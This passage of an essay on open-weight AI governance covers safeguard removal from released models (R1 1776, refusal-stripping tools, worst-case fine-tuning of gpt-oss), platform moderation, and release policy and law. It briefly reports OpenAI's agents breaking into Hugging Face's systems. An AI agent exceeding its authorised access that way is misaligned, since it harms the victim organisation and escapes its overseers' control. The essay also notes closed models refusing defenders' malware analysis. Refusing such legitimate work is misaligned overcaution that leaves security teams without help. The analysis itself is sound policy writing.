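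Copyleft licences survived the same step 39% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that programmers have had decades of practice with copyleft and already use tools that warn them about it, while no such tools exist for AI use restrictions. If that is the reason, many programmers are dropping restrictions because they don't notice them, and better software could help. In the 2025 study, a prototype could suggest an acceptable licence for 86.4% of the violations between models and applications. Correcting those licences would make more people aware of the restrictions but wouldn't force them to comply.

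### Undoing a norm that many people reject

DeepSeek-R1 is a good reason to hesitate before concluding that developers should make safety norms impossible to remove. DeepSeek trained it under constraints that the Chinese state required, so the company wasn't free to decide how the model should answer questions about Tiananmen Square, or to let users vote on it.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 and published the result as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity wrote in *R1 1776* that it wanted to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. For instance, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 had recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

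*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about subjects that are censored in China. Human experts identified about 300 of these subjects, and Perplexity collected 40,000 questions about them and retrained the model on factual answers. It then tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples, and human reviewers and other language models judged whether it was still evasive. Perplexity reported that the model no longer avoided these subjects and reasoned as well as before.

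R1 1776 was then repackaged again. Ollama, another site that distributes models, offers it in two sizes and displays a count of 405,500, apparently of downloads. People who get it there receive Perplexity's rules instead of DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek did most of the training.

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of the censorship built into R1, describes R1 1776 as an advance towards unbiased models. The new version is clearly better for someone who wants to know about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. But Perplexity decided which answers counted as factual, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that it didn't disclose its exact sources. The retraining replaced a state's choices with a company's, and users had no vote on either, though they can retrain the model again if they disagree.

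A BLOOM-style licence could have prevented this, at least on paper. If DeepSeek had prohibited people from removing political refusals and required every derivative to carry the same ban, Perplexity would have needed permission. DeepSeek's permissive licence had no such rule. Governments and companies could use any technical or legal way of making norms permanent to protect norms like R1's. Protecting only legitimate norms would require somebody to decide first which ones are legitimate.

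### Giving credit to the original developer

When a company builds a product on another developer's model, the name of that model is useful safety information. If a homework helper gives a pupil dangerous advice, her school needs to know whether the fault came from the company selling the product or from the underlying model. A fault in the model may also affect other products. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, a single flaw can cause failures in all of them. A customer who doesn't know which model she is using can't tell whether a warning or a corrected version applies to her.

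Even permissive licences require people who redistribute a model to keep its copyright notice. Keeping a notice is much easier than enforcing a ban on imitation, but most applications still omit it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive licences. Among applications built on models that came with the full licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

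Model developers are partly to blame, because 95.8% of the models in those chains didn't include the full licence text. Many had only an "MIT" or "Apache 2.0" label on Hugging Face, so applications built on them had no notice to preserve. The study covered only programs whose code is public. Private products would be even harder for outsiders to check, because they can't search the code for a notice.

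A derivative model can credit the original without keeping its safety norms. Dobby, a blunt-spoken model derived from Meta's Llama, has "Llama" in its full name, as Meta's licence requires. A customer might assume from the name that Dobby follows Meta's rules, but its makers deliberately gave it different ones. A useful notice would name the original model and list the safeguards that the new developer had changed.

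### A vote upstream sets a default

If the invented project lets everyone vote and removal passes, the ban controls only what the project publishes next. The games studio can restore the ability to imitate people by fine-tuning, and the company that builds the final app can choose a version in which somebody else has already restored it. The 912,080 people who voted for removal have therefore chosen only the model's default behavior.

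Defenders of such votes can reply that defaults are powerful because most people keep them. Some end users, such as the pupil with the homework helper, have no choice but to keep them. Tan and colleagues add that developers make some important safety decisions while choosing data and pre-training the model, so much of its safety design is fixed before anyone can download it.

None of the studies of licences and downloads measured how many people keep a model's refusals, but they offer some indirect evidence. About 85% of derivatives had the same licence as their parent, although a programmer can keep the licence and still change the model's behaviour. Downloads are also heavily concentrated, as Linåker and colleagues describe, which helps defaults spread, but some of the most popular models may be versions whose refusals have already changed.

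Download counts give a rough estimate of how many people choose to avoid the defaults. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times carried those figures without independent confirmation. Those downloads are equal to about 2% of the 650 million that a Meta interviewee reported for Llama and its derivatives. The comparison is crude, since the figures cover different models and periods, and people also alter models in other ways. Still, it suggests that the defaults reach many more people than this tool's altered models do.

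The harm to outsiders depends more on which users abandon the default than on how many do. Suppose 400 of the invented project's 40,000 users want to forge harmful messages, and 300 of those are willing to look for an altered copy. The other 39,700 users, more than 99%, keep the default. But if each forger would do the same amount of harm, the default prevents only a quarter of it.

A quarter is still worth having, and the true proportion could be higher, because some people who want to do harm won't go to much trouble. The visitors who asked AI Forensics' decoy tools to undress people in photographs used whatever they found on a public website. A refusal in the most convenient tool would have stopped some of them, at least for a while. The effect weakens as altered models become easier to find, because people who can download a model without a safeguard don't need to know how to remove one.

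Voters could try to choose a default that is harder to remove by deciding what goes into the training data. OpenAI removed some dangerous material from the data for its gpt-oss models, so that they would have less harmful information to reveal even if someone removed their refusals. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that this could leave a model too naive to recognise misuse. Leaving out rare technical information might make a model less useful to someone building a weapon, but leaving out a schoolteacher's messages would do little to protect her, because a forger who has a few of them can paste them into his request and ask for another.

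## Who decides where models are hosted and deployed?

Suppose an open-weight project votes to ban imitation and a hobbyist trains the ability back into the model. She still needs somewhere to publish her version. A hosting platform can refuse to host it, and a company can decline to build it into an app, but neither has to follow the project's vote. The platform could host the hobbyist's version and drop the original, and the company could add a filter stricter than anything the voters considered. Both can also reverse their decisions later, whereas a developer can't recall weights it has released.

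### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face writes its own content policy, and its staff enforce it. *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company particularly emphasizes consent, including people's consent to how others represent them. In principle, this benefits outsiders, because a woman whose face appears in a model has grounds to object even if she has never used the site.

Hugging Face's policy bans malicious models and datasets, sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, and publishing other people's private information without permission, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. For less clear cases, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists three considerations: where a model came from, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. Hugging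 Face also promised in the newsletter to create processes through which contributors and affected people could "inform" these judgements, though the company still makes the decision.

To report a model on Hugging Face, a user clicks a button on the model's page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describes the problem. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion. The uploader can answer there, and everyone can see whether the company responds. But a woman reporting a model that generates fake nudes of her would draw attention to it. If she knows about the company's safety address, she can write to it privately instead.

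The policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, then lets staff ask the uploader for changes, "unrank" the model, label it "Not for All Audiences", restrict interactions with it, remove it, or suspend the account. Unranking presumably leaves a model online but makes it harder to find. That could matter nearly as much as removal on a site where 1% of the models get 99% of the downloads.

Hugging Face's content policy gives few guarantees to an uploader who disagrees with a decision. The company can act against content outside the listed categories, and ConductAtlas points out that the clause allowing this sets no notice period or deadline for appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives uploaders more protection by requiring online platforms to give reasons for a removal and to accept complaints about their decisions for at least six months. People whose reports a platform has rejected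 can also complain, which is important for victims.

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have deliberately altered to remove refusals, so it evidently doesn't treat that as a violation in itself. There are good reasons to allow these models, since researchers use them to study how refusals work, and a ban might have covered R1 1776, Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1 without the Chinese political censorship. Hugging Face can still act if somebody publishes an altered model for a forbidden purpose.

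GitHub, which hosts code, has a written rule for judging a project's purpose by how it is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to, and what support its maintainers give. GitHub could therefore treat two identical models differently if one accompanies a paper on refusals and the other is advertised for making fake nude images of classmates. The rule is sensible, but uploaders can learn to evade it by writing bland descriptions.

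### Three decisions

In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had made the model by fine-tuning an EleutherAI model on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for hate speech, and had then let bots running it post on the board. Hugging Face objected to using the model to generate harmful content on sites that prohibit bots. It based its decision on how people might use the model as well as on the model's content. Some people had already downloaded copies before Hugging Face disabled downloads.

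In the second case, after a private report, a Hugging Face employee told a group called ginigen that its app's gallery contained material that broke the policy. Posting as no-mad in *Illegal or restricted content*, the employee let the group keep editing the app and offered to restore it once the group removed the material or added guardrails. Ginigen only had to reply to the comment to get the app reviewed. This process is quick and fair to an uploader who made a mistake, but the same team flags the app and decides whether to restore it.

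The third case involved models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, some of them teenagers. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 its journalists sent Hugging Face links to every model in the article. The company removed only some of them. It didn't answer when asked whether it looked for such models itself or waited for reports.

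A ban on non-consensual sexual content didn't keep these models off the site. Those that came down did so after a journalist had found them and had embarrassed the company or was about to. Most of the people such models depict can't count on a journalist's attention.

### What Nvidia promised

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026), in Fortune, put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and concluded that Nvidia was paying mostly for Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models.

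Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole AI industry and support open models from every developer. He also promised that users would remain free to choose their own hardware and cloud services, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build on the platform or deploy through it.

These promises mostly address the fear that Nvidia would favour its own chips. The Indian Express (2026) reported that they hadn't convinced everyone, because Nvidia could keep the platform open and still make models run fastest on its hardware. Huang's post doesn't explain who would write the content policy after the sale, who would hear appeals, or how the site would rank models in search results. It mentions safety and model evaluation only as areas Nvidia could help improve.

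A hosting platform can set a norm by ranking models, without banning any. Suppose Hugging Face started listing models that pass a certain safety test above those that don't. Most users would probably pick from the top of the list, so whoever designed the test would influence what millions of people download. This might do a lot of good, but Nvidia, which has itself published more than 500 models on the site, would own the platform that ranks them against its competitors' models.

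One of Nvidia's promises, read literally, conflicts with moderation. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether Nvidia keeps its promises, notes that the company's filing with the US securities regulator commits it to letting people upload and download the models they choose. Hugging Face already prevents this when it removes a deepfake model. Nvidia surely doesn't mean to end all moderation, but a developer whose model Hugging Face removes could cite the promise to contest the removal.

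In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), analyst Zeus Kerravala suggests watching whether Hugging Face's team can still set the platform's policy independently. He thinks the best protection is the threat of a fork. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, likewise told reporters that unhappy users could copy the company's open-source code.

Copying the code is easy, but a rival site would also have to store millions of models, pay for the downloads, and persuade 18 million people to move. The threat to leave is more believable if many large companies would go together, as chipmakers that compete with Nvidia might if the site treated them badly. A few hundred victims of deepfakes can't make that threat, because even if they set up a stricter site, the models they object to would stay on the old one.

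Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hasn't gone through. In October, Reuters cited two unnamed people as saying that US Department of Justice officials had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The report, which NDTV carried as *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, adds that the department may not act. Because its questions are about competition, officials might make Nvidia promise to treat other chipmakers fairly, but they have little reason to ask who decides when a deepfake is taken down.

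Huang resigned on 11 November, and Nvidia gave no reason. Pragya reported in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* that Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI and that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. The securities filing includes three of the four promises that Inside the Suits tracks. It omits the fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia's chips, although Huang made that promise on both Nvidia's blog and his personal account. Even the filing is mainly a statement to investors, and it gives Hugging Face's users no obvious way to enforce the promises in it.

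### A rule from the payment companies

In May 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts image-generation models, announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media reported that the site acted because of pressure from the companies that process its card payments. Neither the women depicted nor the researchers who counted the models had got Civitai to stop hosting them.

Payment processors were protecting their own business, since a processor that handles money for a site full of non-consensual pornography risks lawsuits and bad publicity. They hadn't built or used the models, and they weren't victims of the fake nude images. Civitai could ignore a complaint from an actor, but it would struggle to survive without a way to take its customers' money.

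The result was good for the people depicted, and it came faster than it would have through any of the votes or panels described so far. The processors didn't consult the public or offer anyone an appeal, though a defender could say that markets ought to work this way, with companies refusing to profit from abuse. Civitai's ban also covers harmless caricatures of presidents, which didn't need to be banned to protect victims of deepfakes.

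Pressure from payment companies can also lead sites to remove content that hurts nobody. In July 2025 the video-game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including legal ones, after payment companies objected. The makers of those games had no more say than the women on Civitai had. A payment processor earns very little from any one controversial product and could lose a lot if that product causes a scandal, so it has good reason to be too cautious.

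The ban also didn't destroy the models. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing their work, which was considerate but also helped users who were already organising on Discord to save copies. They moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face, where journalists from Transformer, among others, found them. Payment companies had changed Civitai's rules, but Hugging Face had different rules and different sources of income.

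### What each company along the way can do

Civitai was one of several companies that could have acted against the deepfakes. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* identifies the others. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, wrote it after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. The paper lists 15 ways to prevent, detect or respond to harm from open models and names the organisations that should lead on each. Some of the 15 have more than one lead organisation, so the numbers below add up to more than 15.

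| Who | Strategies it leads | What it could do about fake nude images | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the original developer) | 12 | Screen the training data and build in filters | Can't control copies after release |
| Model adapter (anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes the model) | 1 | Keep the filters or add better ones | May be the person who removed them |
| Hosting service | 5 | Remove models made for this purpose | Can't see what people do with downloads |
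| Application developer (the deployer) | 6 | Detect such images and let people report them | Controls only its own product |

Eight of the provider's 12 strategies are preventive, such as testing the model, filtering its training data and releasing it in stages. Most of that work is possible only before release. Afterwards, the provider can watch public forums, receive reports and stop distributing the model. But Partnership on AI accepts that the provider can't shut down systems other people have built with the weights.

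The only strategy adapters lead on is adding safety measures that suit a particular use, and they share that lead with application developers. This gap is strange because people who change models can remove the provider's safeguards. In 2024, Partnership on AI called this part of the industry young and thought it might deserve closer attention later. That attention now seems due because many people get their models from repackagers.

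A host's power depends on whether it also runs the models. The ginigen app ran on Hugging Face's site, so staff could look at its gallery and ask for changes. When someone downloads a model and uses it at home, Hugging Face sees only the download. Partnership on AI suggests that hosts could at least check a model's documentation before publishing the model, though it warns that this might turn them from neutral platforms into publishers.

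Checking every model would also be expensive. At half an hour each, 3 million models would take 1.5 million hours, or more than 800 people working for a year. Checking only the most popular 1% would take about eight people, which is affordable, and would cover nearly all downloads, so it makes sense for general-purpose models. But it would miss a model of one particular schoolgirl, which will never be among the most popular and can do harm with a single download.

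### When does a modifier become a provider?

European law gives some people who modify AI models duties of their own. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally counts as a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

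R1 1776 shows how high that threshold is. DeepSeek trained the base model underneath R1 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Training on each token takes roughly the same amount of computing power at either stage, so a modifier would reach the threshold at about a third of that number, or 4.9 trillion tokens. Perplexity collected 40,000 questions. Suppose each question and its answer came to 2,000 tokens, and Perplexity trained the model on all of them three times:

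40,000 × 2,000 × 3 = 240 million tokens

Perplexity's training changed the model's answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square crackdown, but the company would have needed to do about 20,000 times as much training to count as a provider of the new model. Other ways of removing refusals need hardly any training.

A modifier often can't find out how much computing power the original developer used, so the Commission offers fixed thresholds as a fallback. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations if the original model is in the most advanced class, which the law treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification, such as the new training data. If the original was in the most advanced class, the modifier also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice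 sets out these duties in detail.

The Commission had good reasons to set a high threshold. Hugging Face hosts more than a million derivative models, many made by students and hobbyists, and most involve no changes that would concern a regulator. Computing power is also easier to measure than danger. But it's a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model less safe, since removing a safeguard usually takes much less computing power than adding an ability.

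A narrower duty might work better for small developers who modify models. Rules could require anyone who publishes a modified model to declare whether they deliberately weakened its refusals, however little computing power they used. The declaration would take a minute and would help honest deployers choose a model. It wouldn't stop a dishonest uploader, but a false declaration would give a platform a simple reason to remove the model.

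The AI Act already applies a test of purpose to products. If a company adapts a general chatbot to mark school exams, which the law treats as a high-risk use, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then meet a provider's duties, even if it didn't retrain the model.

### Should responsibility follow control?

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, similarly argues that each person or company should answer for the choices it controls. The developer of a closed model makes most of those choices itself, whereas several organisations share them when a model is open. With open weights, the developer controls testing and release, the platform controls what it shows about a model's origin, and the company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach. Buytaert holds users responsible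 for deliberate misuse.

Suppose a coding assistant generates a command that would delete a company's database. Whether the company loses its data depends on what permissions the assistant has, whether a person must approve the command, and whether anyone kept a backup. The model's developer chose none of these, so it would be odd to hold the developer solely responsible. Doing so might also make the company careless about its backups.

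Buytaert once wanted a software equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, but now thinks software should be regulated more like cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and drivers have to pass a test. Many American states also hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then causes a crash.

The obvious objection to basing responsibility on who has control at the time of the harm is that an open-weight developer lacks control because it chose to give it up. Suppose two companies make the same image editor. One keeps it closed, receives 1,000 requests a week to undress people, and has to answer for any that it fails to block. The other publishes the weights and never sees the requests. The second company would owe its victims less even though it made the abuse easier, so a developer could avoid responsibility for a model by publishing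 it.

Buytaert partly accepts this. He calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release and recognises that publication may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. But he is referring to mass casualties and similar disasters, and explicitly excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. He would rely on people downstream of the release to deal with a forged message or a fake nude image. That works if the forger uses a company's app. If the forger runs the model on his own computer, nobody else has any control over it, and the victim may never find out who he is.

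His own example of the bar suggests a better answer. The bar doesn't control the car, but it is responsible because it could see what was likely to happen and could easily have stopped serving. A developer can't see individual users that way, but it can predict that some will try to undress people in images, and it can take precautions that last after release. For example, Partnership on AI recommends keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in training data, so that models are less able to combine them. A developer that skipped this step should share responsibility for the results, even though someone else typed the request.

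Answering for a decision is also different from having a right to make it. The payment processors in effect controlled Civitai's rule about real people, so under Buytaert's principle they should have to defend it in public, including to people whose harmless work it removed. This would be an improvement, but it wouldn't give the women depicted any power over the next rule, because the principle applies to whoever already has control, and outsiders have hardly any.

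### A victim that needed fewer refusals

Hugging Face wanted a model with fewer restrictions in July 2026, when its staff were working out what OpenAI's agents had done after breaking into its systems. Closed AI tools blocked the investigation, according to The Indian Express, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions.

Closed models refuse some requests to protect people from hackers. But an investigator has to paste in malicious code and ask how it works, which looks a lot like what an attacker would do. A rule that protects most outsiders therefore got in the way of Hugging Face just after it was hacked. Hugging Face might well have supported that rule if it had voted on it in June.

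TIKR's *Nvidia Agrees to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*, a post on an investment site, describes the model Hugging Face used as Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model. If that is right, a Chinese developer first decided what the model should refuse, Nvidia could change those decisions, and Hugging Face chose to use the result for something the closed tools wouldn't do. Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission, which saved time during the break-in.

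Supporters of open weights have used this story effectively, and it is central to the Open Secure AI Alliance's argument that defenders need models they can run themselves. The argument is strong for a company with skilled security staff and its own computers, but weaker for a small charity or school, which would need someone else to run the model.

Developers of closed models could partly address this by verifying in advance who is a genuine defender and relaxing refusals for them. Hugging Face would probably have qualified, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might not. The closed developer would decide who qualifies.

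## Who should decide whether the weights are released at all?

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes one decision for defenders and attackers alike, and no later vote can reverse it. The maker of a closed model can instead reduce refusals for a security team alone and restore them later.

Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 90% chance of being safe to release and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a safe model would do 100 points of good, and releasing a dangerous one would do 500 points of harm. The developer can release the model now or test it for three months. The tests would catch four in five dangerous models and never reject a safe one, but the delay would reduce the good done by a safe model to 90 points.

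| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the model | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) = 40 | (0.9 × 90) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 500) = 71 |
| The developer can withdraw it after 50 points of harm | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 50) = 85 | (0.9 × 90) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 50) = 80 |

A developer that could withdraw its model if it proved dangerous should release it immediately and watch what happens. A developer that couldn't withdraw it should test first, even though releasing now still looks worthwhile on average. The answer depends heavily on the 10% and 500-point figures, and the developer currently estimates both.

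### How OpenAI released gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of its gpt-oss models for more safety testing. Its researchers expected people to remove the models' refusals, so they tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become without them. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system.

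The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The altered model was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially increase the danger.

According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that gpt-oss was below the "High" level. The group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision. OpenAI also showed its methods to outside experts, including the testing organisations METR and SecureBio, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It published the weights on 5 August.

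Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI decided to release the weights of gpt-oss without external oversight. Their objection is a little harsh, since outside experts improved the tests, but those experts had no power to stop the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. People have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals, so OpenAI was right to test the model with its refusals removed.

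### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

A year later the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access through its own service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Z.AI's partners could try the model itself, while OpenAI's outside experts mainly reviewed its methods. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.AI could still have kept the weights private. Early access also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same model.

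This account comes from Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, and relies on the company's own statement. They don't say who the partners were, what the partners found, or what would have happened if one had objected. Security firms are also likely to look for hacking abilities, but much less likely to check whether the model helps people forge messages from schoolteachers.

### Green, yellow and red zones

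Under Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework, developers would sort models into three zones. If a model's risk is acceptable even after somebody removes the safeguards, it belongs in the green zone and its developer can publish it. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages, restrict who can download it, or offer it through a service while considering whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

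To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to assume the worst about misuse, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards for everyone else. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous in an open one.

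Judging how well society could withstand harm is especially hard because a release reaches every country at once. Suppose a model makes it easier to attack hospital computers. A large American hospital may have a security team that can repair its systems within a week, while a rural clinic elsewhere has no such team. A developer that considers only the hospital may put the model in the green zone and leave the clinic exposed, but one that considers only the clinic may never publish a capable model. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment, so the developer still has to decide whose weaknesses to consider.

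Tse and colleagues also recommend outside audits for models more capable than the best closed ones. But under their proposal the developer still assigns the zone, and no outside body has the power to overrule that decision. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, people can only try to limit the damage, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or removing copies from hosting platforms.

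### Tiers set by a shared standard

Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, propose a tiered approach in which more capable models would face stricter conditions before release. The weights of the most dangerous models might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. They compare this to how hospitals restrict access to medical databases.

Restricting downloads is hard when one recipient can share the weights with everyone else. Meta gave the first Llama model's weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

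The stronger part of the proposal is that every developer would follow the same standard. Suppose ten developers each train an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one releases its model. A single shared judgement would reduce that to 10%, even if it were no more accurate than one developer's.

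The same arithmetic is a reason not to give too many people a veto. If any of ten reviewers can block a safe model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that it is never released.

Özcan and her co-authors expect standards to develop through both voluntary agreements and binding laws. A law could give someone outside the company the power to refuse a release, but they don't propose anyone for that role.

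### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. A developer might begin by letting a small group use the model through its service, then open the service to everyone while watching for abuse, and finally publish the weights.

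A company could also add a stage in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines. This gives customers many of the benefits of open weights, but the company can still monitor their use and cut off their access. Unlike the early Llama researchers, these customers never receive a file they could post online.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling and gave four organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable people, including those at risk of suicide. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

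The four organisations tested much more than hacking and biology, which is encouraging. But Thinking Machines decided what their results meant for the release. It describes its approach as a high-level framework, not a complete standard, and plans to publish the conditions under which it would stop. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. Its brevity makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's reasoning.

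### "No worse than what is already available"

OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their releases partly by comparing the new models with existing ones. This is reasonable up to a point, because withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already download an equally dangerous one.

But each release can change the baseline for the next. Suppose developers consider a model acceptable if it is no more than 10% more dangerous than the worst one already available. After eight such releases, the worst available model could be more than twice as dangerous as it was at the start (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the total increase. A model that one company releases without testing also makes it easier for the next company to defend releasing its own.

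OpenAI's comparison with o3 has a further weakness. Even if the two models had the same abilities, gpt-oss would be riskier to release, because OpenAI could still withdraw o3.

### Can anyone outside the developer refuse?

| Release or proposal | Who classifies the model? | What do outsiders do? | Can an outsider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Review the testing methods | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Test the model before release | None is known to have that power |
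| Zones (Tse and colleagues) | The developer | Audit the most capable models | No |
| Tiers (Özcan and colleagues) | Not settled | Help to write shared standards | Only if a law allows it |
| Stages (Thinking Machines) | The developer | Test the model before release | No |

Developers know their own models best, but they also want to release them, and the people a model could harm have no way to stop the release. Thinking Machines could listen to all four testers and still publish the weights over their objections. An outsider could block a release only if a contract or a law gave them that right.

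### The White House leaves open weights alone

The American government has so far left the decision to developers. Fortune (2024) wrote that the Commerce Department, in a report President Biden had ordered, saw no need to restrict open models at that time.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to create a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. Officials showed AI companies the details on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the programme covers only closed models and would give the government 30 days to review each one. The framework also cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Chinese open-weight models are exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

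The White House hasn't given its reasons for the exemption. Tech Brew suggests that a review would have little effect, since anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after downloading it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on similar grounds, arguing that treating open and closed models identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

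Both are right that testing refusals would achieve little, but a government could test what a model can do once its refusals are removed, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. Because safeguards are easy to remove, the weeks before release are the government's best chance to learn how dangerous the model is. A voluntary programme may still achieve little, especially with Chinese companies, which have no obvious reason to submit their models to the US government.

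The White House also doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Voters therefore can't judge whether the tests for closed models are good or whether open ones should face them too. The exemption for open-weight models may not last, since officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

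### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report on any new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer would need to publish another report after a substantial change, which could include releasing the weights of a previously closed model. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

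A developer could publish its risk report and the weights together, in which case people would learn about the risks too late to object. Requiring the report a month before the weights would give outsiders time to find mistakes, though they still couldn't refuse the release.

Larger developers would have more duties. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety rules. One that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether those rules were adequate.

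A bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Someone outside the company could then block a release, but only in an emergency. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk from a model that helped strangers imitate thousands of schoolteachers, one at a time, probably wouldn't meet that definition.

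The bill partly avoids the problem of comparing each model with the last. A developer can discount dangerous information that is already public only if people can find it outside AI models, so it couldn't excuse its model merely because a rival's gives the same instructions. Elsewhere, though, the bill covers help with weapons only when that help "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available.

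LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might get a vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

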